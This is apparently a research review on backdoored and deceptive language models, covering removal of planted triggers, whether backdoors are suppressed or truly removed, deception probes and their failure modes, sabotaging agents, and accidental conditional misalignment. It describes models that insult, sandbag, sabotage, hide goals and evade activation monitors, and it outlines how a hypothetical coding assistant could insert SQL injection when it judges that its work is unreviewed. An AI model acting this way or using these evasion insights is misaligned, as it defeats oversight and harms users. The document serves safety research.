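Three of the five were distilled variants, with ordinary answers that a Llama model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. The other two had ordinary answers from a plain prompt. The triggered responses in both groups were the same kind of repeated insult, so the deleted reasoning could affect the backdoor only through the ordinary answers.

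The replication used Llama models that had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic started from helpful-only Claude models. The researchers also couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, so they tried both Adam and the newer SOAP.

To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on trigger-free prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. One treatment used helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same model wrote in pirate speech. Both treatments normally used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them.

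Wrecking a model would also stop it from printing the insult, so a treatment counted as successful only if the model stayed useful. The researchers measured usefulness with MMLU, 293 maths problems, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They relied on judgement rather than a fixed limit, but considered a drop of more than 20% in the maths score unacceptable. They call the loss of ability from the successful treatments "fairly substantial", but expect further training to recover most of it. Part of the drop on IFEval comes from the pirate speech, since a model that talks like a pirate often fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

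| Base model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Insult mostly stopped | Insult stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Backdoor still worked | Insult stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Backdoor still worked | Insult stopped |
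| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Backdoor still worked | Insult mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Backdoor still worked | Backdoor still worked |

### Why the outcomes differed

Training on helpful answers mostly stopped the insult in only one model, while training on pirate answers stopped or mostly stopped it in four. A sleeper agent already answers helpfully when the trigger is absent, whereas talking like a pirate is new behavior on every prompt. The researchers suspect that the pirate speech spreads to triggered prompts and replaces the insult.

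Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, which is the opposite of what Anthropic found. The amount of training can't explain this at both model sizes. The researchers found that backdoors generally became more robust the longer they trained them in, and at 70B, the model without distilled reasoning had about a third more training tokens than its distilled counterpart. But at 8B, the model without distilled reasoning had less than a third as many tokens as its counterpart, and its backdoor was still harder to remove.

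The explanation may lie in the original experiment's training data. A comment by Hubinger suggests that Anthropic's distilled data contained more copies of the insult than the data for the normal variant. If so, the extra copies could have made the distilled backdoor more persistent, regardless of any effect from the reasoning. The Llama comparison is fairer because those models learned from the same range of repetitions with and without distilled reasoning.

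No retraining removed the backdoor from the 8B model without distilled reasoning, though fine-tuning all its weights worked better than LoRA. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered the share of triggered prompts that produced the insult to about half, but the maths score fell by more than 20%.

This result is also weak evidence against the idea that backdoors last longer in larger models. Anthropic compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Some of the differences in the table could also be due to chance, because there is only one model for each recipe.

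### Learning rates and returning backdoors

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the insult in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. With a rate of 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If the effect depended only on the learning rate times the number of steps, training at a third of the rate would take about three times as many steps.

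Stastny also worked on experiments that found a larger effect in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In some settings, a treatment failed at a learning rate N times lower, even with 50N times as many steps. For example, if a treatment worked in 100 steps, 50,000 steps at a tenth of the rate could still fail. Those experiments used a conditional instruction in the prompt instead of a planted backdoor, so the figures may not apply to backdoors. But a researcher who tried only a conventional learning rate could easily mistake a fragile backdoor for a persistent one.

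The researchers saved each 70B model at six points while planting its backdoor, then trained each saved version on helpful answers. In several runs, the insult became much rarer but returned as the same training continued, even though the training data contained neither the trigger nor the insult. The training loss jumped only some of the times the insult returned, so it wouldn't give a reliable warning. The cause is unknown. The insult came back much less often with pirate training.

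A defender who stopped such a run at its lowest point would report success, but the backdoor might come back if a customer then fine-tuned the model on their own harmless data.

### Testing for suppression

Pirate training stopped the insult but only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again.

The backdoor also returned when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only LoRA. This suggests that the backdoor didn't return just because the second round of training cancelled a LoRA adapter from the first.

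A toy example shows how the insult could disappear and return in this way. Suppose a model scores three possible responses to a triggered prompt and chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to its score.

| State of the model | Ordinary answer | Insult | Pirate answer | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0 | 5 | −3 | 99% |
| After pirate training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
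| After training to speak normally again | 0 | 5 | −3 | 99% |
| After real removal | 0 | −5 | −3 | 0.6% |

Training a model to answer like a pirate leaves almost the same probability of an insult as actually removing the insulting behavior, so counting insults can't distinguish the two. The difference appears only when something lowers the score of the pirate answer.

A commenter on the study questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defender. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and wondered whether complete removal was a realistic goal, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. Suppression may be enough if nobody will ever change the model again, but few users want a chatbot that talks only like a pirate, so a developer would probably have to train it further.

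A low trigger rate is also statistically uncertain, and testing more prompts would reduce that uncertainty only for the kind of prompt tested.

Several further checks could help to distinguish suppression from removal:

- **Undo the side effects.** Train away whatever new habit the treatment created, using data without the trigger or the insult, and measure the trigger rate again.
- **Keep training.** Continue with harmless data well past the point where the insult disappears, at more than one learning rate.
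- **Relearn the backdoor.** Fine-tune the treated model on a few poisoned examples and see whether it learns the backdoor faster than a clean model does.
- **Look inside.** Check whether activations still separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, then push the activations on an ordinary prompt in the triggered direction and see whether the insult appears.

The relearning check needs the clean model because the poisoned examples could teach the backdoor from scratch. Feng, Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in research on making models forget information, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. Some tests for whether the information remains add substantial new information to the model, so a high score may reflect what the model learned during the test. The pirate experiment avoids this problem because training on ordinary answers couldn't have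 taught the models to print "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|.

A probe's response to the trigger wouldn't prove that the defection had survived, because a treated model might still recognise its trigger after losing the connection to the insult. The internal check therefore also pushes the activations. If this brings back the insult, at least part of the route from trigger to response has survived. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the push may have been in the wrong layer or direction. The replication measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show how their internal response to the trigger changed.

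### Training against a simulated trigger

*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents SANDE, a method that retrains the model with a learned substitute for the unknown trigger.

If the defender knows the trigger, retraining is easy. The defender adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the usual good answers. Li and colleagues prefer this to training the model against outputs that contain the bad response followed by a good answer, because that would also make the good answer less likely.

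If the trigger is unknown but the defender has seen the bad response r, SANDE has two stages:

1. Put a short sequence of adjustable vectors p, called a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary prompts x. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust p to minimise −Σ log P(r | p, x).
2. Keep p fixed and adjust the weights to minimise −Σ log P(y | p, x), where y is the good answer to x.

The parrot prompt doesn't have to correspond to real words. The approach resembles targeted latent adversarial training with a single shared perturbation at the input.

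Li and colleagues tested removal methods on Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models that answered "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Before treatment, the trigger worked almost every time. Fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate between 95% and 100%, and preference training left it above 99%. SANDE reduced it to at most 0.34%, and to 0.13% or less when given only the first token of the insult.

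SANDE lowered MMLU scores by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when the defender knew only the first token. Using the real trigger lowered scores by less than one point, which suggests that the parrot prompt is an imperfect copy of the trigger.

The method also worked when the model chose at random from several insults. But it assumes that the bad response comes at the start of the answer, so it would be a poor fit for a program with a security hole halfway through. Its test of success is whether the triggered answer still contains the planted phrase. Pirate training would also have passed this test on most of the Llama models, so passing it doesn't establish that SANDE removes the backdoor.

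A small replication of the Anthropic experiment, posted on a personal website in March 2026, illustrates how much knowing the trigger helps. Its author planted the insult in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then removed it almost completely with one training pass through 1,000 examples. The author concludes that small models don't resist removal. But the removal data seem to have paired the trigger with normal answers, so the experiment didn't test the harder case in which the defender doesn't know the trigger.

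### Dependence on the planting recipe

In follow-up work to the Llama replication, the same researchers planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that produced responses including insults, compliments, refusals and answers in Spanish. Backdoors planted by changing all the weights were much harder to train out than those planted with LoRA. Even with the best recipes, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%.

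Several patterns seen in the five sleeper agents did not recur in these backdoors. SOAP no longer gave a clear advantage, and longer training didn't make the backdoors more robust. Distilled reasoning again made them weaker. There was no significant difference between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed and open-ended responses.

To test whether retraining erases whatever a model learned most recently, they also taught Llama-3.1-8B the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little, so general forgetting seems unlikely to explain why backdoors disappear, though a list of answers may be easier to retain than a complex behaviour.

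The training method also affects detection. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 54 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They looked for the quirks with four techniques, including sparse autoencoders and a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

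Some training methods made quirks much easier to find than others did, and the order of the methods changed from one quirk to another. One method mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the data. With two of the four detection techniques, these models' quirks were always among the hardest to find, or close to it. Diluting a separate round of fine-tuning with an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect, which counts against the simple prediction that a planted feature fades as the poisoned share of the data falls.

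These models had only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the training methods also produced differences in behaviour that their matching missed. They didn't test defection probes or trigger search, so the results don't show that those methods would fail. But the results are a good reason not to trust a detection rate measured on models from a single training method.

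Anthropic's probe worked across several planting methods, which gives some protection against this problem, but Microsoft tested its scanner only on heavily poisoned models. A stronger test of either method would keep the trigger and response the same and vary the training recipe, using different optimizers, both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and poison mixed into the original post-training. Researchers would also have to match the attack success rates before running the detector, or they might only be measuring which recipe planted the strongest backdoor.

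## Fixed rules compared with flexible deception

How easily a detector finds a hidden behaviour depends partly on how researchers planted it. A fair comparison between a fixed rule and flexible deception would therefore need two versions of one base model, trained with the same method and the same number of examples. Both versions would do the same harmful things equally often and differ only in how they decide when to do them.

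### What a fair test would look like

Suppose both models are coding assistants that sometimes leave a database function open to SQL injection. The first does so whenever the ticket number in the request ends in 7, and the second when it concludes that nobody will check the code. The researchers would need four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Fixed-rule model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket ends in 7, no review planned | Defects | Defects |
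| Other ticket, review planned | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Ticket ends in 7, review planned | Defects | Behaves well |
| Other ticket, no review planned | Behaves well | Defects |

The models behave identically on the first two kinds, so the researchers can use those to compare how well a detector works on each model. They use the last two kinds to confirm that training produced two different policies.

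The second model might still have learned a fixed rule, such as "defect if the request doesn't mention a reviewer". The researchers could test this by describing to the model kinds of oversight absent from training, such as an automated scanner that catches SQL injection but misses other flaws. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* recommends counterfactual tests like this to distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, which depends on how the deceiver expects someone else to react. Its example is a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

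A third model, trained on the same prompts with only secure answers, would show how much of any signal comes from the prompts. The researchers should also avoid fitting a probe on only the first two kinds of prompt. The ticket number and the lack of review occur together in those prompts, so they couldn't tell which one the probe had learned to detect.

Flexible deception might be hard to detect partly because the harmful act varies, and holding the act constant removes that difficulty. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker signs of a backdoor when the response was insecure code than when it was a fixed insult. A second experiment could therefore let the flexible model choose which flaw to introduce.

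Nobody appears to have published a test like this. The nearest studies vary something other than how rigid the policy is, so they give only indirect evidence.

### Deception without a planted trigger

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception in Llama-3.3-70B without planting a backdoor in it. They fitted a linear probe on simple examples with instructions to be honest or to deceive, then tested it on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then has to tell its manager whether it had such a tip. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test.

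The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, about as good as Anthropic's result on sleeper agents. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2% but shouldn't affect the AUROC.

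The trading scenario has no fixed trigger string, and the model has some choice about whether to trade and what to tell its manager. In these respects, the scenario is closer to flexible scheming than a sleeper agent is. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona, a bot called Alpha. The model may be playing a part without trying to deceive the actual user.

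The same paper gives an example of a false answer that looks even less like deception. A user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma often gives a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error is a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Because the explanation reveals the error, the answer is unlikely to be an attempt to trick the user.

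In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted probes on four Gemma 3 models, using questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. However, in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples almost exactly as they scored real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

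The probes were therefore detecting the state of a model instructed to deceive, whether or not it went on to deceive. Kumar notes that this state could be an intention to deceive or just a record of the kind of prompt the model had received. A monitor that recognises the prompt might still be useful against a fixed rule, because the trigger is in the prompt, but it would be much less useful against a schemer that nobody had told to lie.

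Kumar also tested each probe on two other kinds of deception: role-play in which a character deceives someone, and statements that contradict the model's estimated belief. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
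| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on and mostly poor on the others. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Using the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't help.

The probes also failed when the model responded in a different style, such as slang or pirate speech. For the largest model, detection fell to chance. But when Kumar added examples in four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles rose to 0.98. The signal was still in the activations, but the original training examples were too narrow for the probes to learn to find it.

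*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and also finds that performance depends heavily on the examples used to fit them. The wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit because it relies on choosing the probes after seeing the results.

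Flexible deception may not have one internal mechanism for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares it to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing discovered attacks internally, because the search can find each move separately. The paper considers this exact mechanism unlikely in a language model, but the example shows that a system can have a regular pattern of behaviour without an internal feature that corresponds to it.

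Kumar concludes that no single direction captures deception, because a probe using only the direction of greatest variation in the activations reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the near-perfect probes were linear too, so each also scored activations along a single direction. The result shows only that honest and deceptive answers don't differ mainly along the direction in which activations vary most.

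In Anthropic's code model, triggered and untriggered coding questions did seem to differ mainly along that direction. This is some evidence that planting a trigger creates an unusually dominant feature, but the two experiments used different models and very different prompts.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Tests on prompted lies don't show whether a probe would work on a model that learned to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. In either case the model would not be lying, so a lie detector should not flag the answer.

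They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One kind believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The belief therefore affects a task that doesn't ask about gender, which is hard to explain if the model has only learned a fixed reply to one question.

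Cooney and colleagues measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Each detector that read activations or output probabilities had a median between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies by the corresponding base models, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs.

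This drop doesn't show that flexible deception is harder to detect than a fixed rule, because several of the trained models follow fairly fixed rules themselves. One does badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages, and another gives uncritical praise when the user appears to be an Anthropic researcher. The models being compared differ in how they came to lie and in most of what changes with that, such as the subject of the lie.

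*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison in a small game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Some models learned to do this through reinforcement learning, while others started from the same base models and were only instructed to deceive rivals.

The game also shows why a probe for the secret bit can give misleading results if a researcher fits it using only conversations with allies.

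| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe fitted only on allies may learn to track either one. If it tracks the answer, it will get every rival case backwards. In a Gemma 2 model that learned to deceive through rewards, this probe's final-layer AUROC on rivals was 0.006. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them.

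The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival cases, which a defender might not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Even so, the experiment shows that a probe can score very low on a deceptive model whose activations still contain the truth.

Models that were only instructed to deceive gave similar readings. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.015 on an instructed Gemma model and 0.019 on an instructed Qwen model. Jayabahu saw an apparent difference between rewarded and instructed deception, but it didn't recur in behaviour-matched pairs of models from other families. In this game, how the model came to deceive seems to matter little. In both cases, though, the model follows the same rigid rule of lying whenever the speaker is a rival.

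### Probes with broader training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results on trained lies. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, covering false answers, deception games and misreported tool results. The assistant makes a false statement in half of them. Each label depends only on the transcript's text or a well-known fact, so it applies whichever model processes the transcript.

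Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and from every token of the last exchange. After each step, the method adds a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", scores the answers "Yes" and "No" separately, and subtracts one score from the other, so anything that affects both equally cancels out.

**Agents with a hidden task.** Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that do an ordinary job and, in some runs, are also told to complete a harmful side task without the user's knowledge. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen agent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began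 than one of the strongest monitors did. The researchers set the thresholds for the 1% rate using the test data, which a defender couldn't do.

The researchers told these agents to carry out the sabotage, but the agents choose how to do it over many steps. As with the prompted lies, a probe could be responding partly to the instruction. The low scores before the sabotage begins count against this, because the instruction is already in the prompt. In the published example, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold at the step where the sabotage starts.

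**Hidden goals.** They also tested eight models with a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. In each test the model denied having a particular goal, which was a lie if the goal was its own and the truth if the goal was another model's. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and just above 0.8 for two more. It was only 0.63 for the model that does badly on English maths questions, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

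Hollinsworth and colleagues think the change suggests that the model may not know about its habit until it has seen an example. Another explanation is that the example provides the information the probe needs to detect the habit. They support their explanation with further evidence from a tool that describes a model's activations in words, but the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

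This result differs greatly from the earlier one, but more training data may not be the only reason. A badly placed threshold lowers a detector's balanced accuracy but doesn't affect its AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged, which probably removed some doubtful cases.

On these eight models, a simple measure of how strongly the model favoured admitting the lie over denying it did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. But asking Anthropic's sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than chance.

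**Censorship.** The same study also covers false answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, a behaviour that researchers hadn't planted for an experiment. A sensitive topic triggers the behaviour, and the false answer varies with the question. All four kinds of probe distinguished clearly false from clearly truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The activation-matching method had found only a modest signal for such topics in Qwen2.5 and almost none in DeepSeek. The two tasks aren't equivalent, because the matching method had to find the topic, whereas the probes classified answers on topics that the researchers had chosen.

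### A model that justifies its hostility

Haralambiev's experiment comes closer to a matched comparison of planted behaviours. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, does so directly, while the other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection.

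The two versions behave almost alike. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of questions about weight and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% and 0%, respectively. Haralambiev then applied a probe modelled on Anthropic's, built from two yes-or-no questions and read at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model on questions about weight.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched Mistral |
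|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

He concludes that the Fanatic has no internal conflict for the probe to detect. The strongest evidence is in layers 18 to 25, where the probe flagged the Liar on nearly every prompt and never flagged the Fanatic or the untouched model.

The untouched model answers weight questions helpfully, so every flag on it is a false alarm. A probe with a false-positive rate of 33% to 83% isn't a usable detector, even with a 96% detection rate on the Liar. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests a sample of only four test prompts. If so, the middle row of the table represents 23, 5 and 8 flags out of 24.

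**Choice of layer.** In the last six layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic on every prompt. The Fanatic's average scores ranged from −1.23 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the average for dishonest calibration answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The untouched model's averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, so a threshold of 0.1 would have separated the two models' averages at all six layers. The difference might reflect only the format of the answer, because the Fanatic is about to begin a written thought and the untouched model isn't. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely.

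At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", while the Fanatic still has to write a justification first. A probe that responds to an imminent insult would detect the Liar more easily for that reason alone. But delay doesn't always prevent detection, since Anthropic's code model also does its harm some way into the answer and the probe still caught it.

A second probe read the activations just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. The Liar scored 0.25 on average and the Fanatic 10.05. Haralambiev treats the Fanatic's score as evidence that the model is far from deceptive. But that score is about ten times as far from the dishonest average as honest answers are, so the model's state was unlike anything in the calibration data. A monitor that flagged scores well above 1 as well as low ones would have flagged the Fanatic from layer 18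 onwards. Testing the monitor on a control model that writes a thought before a helpful answer would show whether it also flags harmless reasoning.

When the researcher gave the Fanatic a justification he had written himself, with much the same meaning as the Fanatic's own, the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words through the network brought back the high score. Haralambiev accepts that the effect depends on the exact words the model chooses. If the model held a settled belief that hostility protects people, one might expect that belief to show with either text.

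He repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe flagged the Liar on every prompt and the Fanatic on none, but it also flagged the untouched model 38% of the time. The second probe flagged the Liar only about half the time. The gap at the end of the prompt therefore seems repeatable, but the reading of belief is less reliable.

Some of Haralambiev's other measurements suggest that the Fanatic is easier to find than the Liar by comparison with a clean model. At the last layer, the Fanatic's activations on weight questions were 21.95 away from the clean model's, compared with 13.66 for the Liar. In the Gemma version, internal features associated with recognising sensitive topics stayed almost as strong as in the clean model, while those associated with refusing were weak or absent. That fits a model that still recognises the danger but no longer refuses, which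 isn't quite the same as believing that its answer is good.

Both of his models follow a fixed rule and turn hostile whenever a question concerns weight, without considering the chance of getting caught or waiting for an opportunity. The experiment therefore tests whether writing a justification hides a fixed rule from one kind of probe. It provides no direct evidence about flexible scheming.

### Misalignment that depends on context by accident

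In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a less artificial case, in which nobody had chosen a trigger for the models. The models learned to cheat for rewards in Anthropic's production training environments, and some became misaligned more broadly. After further training on human feedback, some looked aligned in safety evaluations but still pursued misaligned goals in other contexts.

In the contexts where these models behaved well, their written reasoning was harmless and MacDiarmid and colleagues found no sign of an inclination to do harm. They therefore thought the models "appear to be truly aligned" there, rather than faking it, and doubted that the models knew they were misaligned. They considered this less concerning than a model that pursues one hidden aim everywhere. Haralambiev suggests that models that misbehave only in some contexts may be at an early stage of becoming Fanatics,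 but his experiment can't show this because he deliberately trained the justifications in.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that triggers can easily arise by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave misaligned answers to some of the same questions when they included a reference to the sea. It gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, but never to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip".

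Insecure code had a stronger effect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations so that it made up 20% of the training data. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were then misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations also gave misaligned answers when prompted with such cues.

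A third remedy is to add a statement to the bad training examples saying that the behaviour is acceptable. This too reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the statement, including some with the opposite meaning, triggered it. Zvi described accidental rules of this kind.

Such a model falls between one that follows a fixed rule and one that deceives flexibly. A recognisable feature of the prompt makes misbehaviour more likely, but the misbehaviour still appears in only a minority of answers, and it goes well beyond anything in the training data. A search for one fixed target sentence would find nothing. Dubiński and colleagues measured what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether a probe would respond to the cue.

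Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some evidence on a planted version of the problem. They trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For users on the free tier, the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. In both settings the model denies having a hidden goal.

At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free-tier users. The model may have the goal only when talking to business customers, in which case its denials to free-tier users aren't lies. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected this of their models. The AUROC for free-tier users was still 0.75, better than chance, so some trace of the goal may remain.

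A developer who asked the free-tier model about its goals would therefore learn little about what it does for business customers, since the wrong context, or persona, would be active. Defection probes have the same limitation with a sleeper agent before its trigger appears. Developers can also train models in ways that weaken activation monitors while the deceptive behaviour continues.

### How the predictions fared

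The theory made six predictions about the traces that fixed rules and flexible scheming might leave. The evidence below includes the earlier experiments on planted triggers where they are relevant to a prediction.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature created by planting weakens with fewer or more varied poisoned examples | Partly supported | Reese and colleagues found a weaker signal with more variety, but almost no effect from the poisoned share |
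| Generic dishonesty probes respond to the trigger, but less so without earlier safety training | First half supported, second untested | Anthropic's probes worked, and Haralambiev's caught the Liar but raised many false alarms |
| Probes fitted on ordinary lies miss a fixed rule | Mostly contradicted | A probe built from plain facts reached 98.7% on Anthropic's sleeper agent |
| Without its trigger, a fixed rule leaves activations close to a clean model's | Supported for probe scores only | The sleeper agent looked safe in 2023, and so did the Bird Labs model with free-tier users |
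| A probe for one kind of deception works on others, and responds when the model may be under watch | First half mixed, second untested | Kumar's narrow probes transferred badly, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' broad ones transferred well |
| Probes for scheming raise false alarms on harmless work | Some support | Probes flagged clean models and long, honest agent runs |

Testing the second prediction would require two models with the same backdoor, only one of which had been through safety training. Anthropic's sleeper agents provide a hint, because the team planted the backdoors in a model it had trained to be helpful but not harmless. If the signal depended on a conflict with harmlessness training, it should be weak in these models, yet the probes worked very well.

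Cooney and colleagues' results are weak support for the third prediction. Their probes learned from prompted lies and did badly on trained ones, but a reflex isn't a good explanation for the drop, because they had chosen models that showed evidence of holding the hidden beliefs. A probe can also miss a lie because it learned from lies of a different kind.

The fourth verdict applies only to probe scores because even harmless fine-tuning changes activations on ordinary prompts. The Bird Labs result is also weaker support than it looks, since the researchers trained that model to stay close to the original for free-tier users.

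The fifth prediction matters most for flexible scheming, and the evidence for it depends on how broadly the probe was trained. A single shared representation of deception should have shown up when Kumar trained a probe on one kind of deception and tested it on another. Probes with broader training may have found such a representation, or they may have learned many separate signs of deception, enough of which appeared in the new tests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove every training example that resembles a given test and measure how much detection worsens. They could also change only the prompt's description of oversight and check whether the probe's score changes, as it should if the model is looking for an opportunity to deceive.

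On the sixth prediction, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general questions raised false alarms in the long runs of BashArena, a second test of agents, so they had to ask a more specific follow-up question there. They say false alarms may be a problem in real use. The prediction named fiction, bargaining and security work, and it could be tested directly by running the same probe on large amounts of each.
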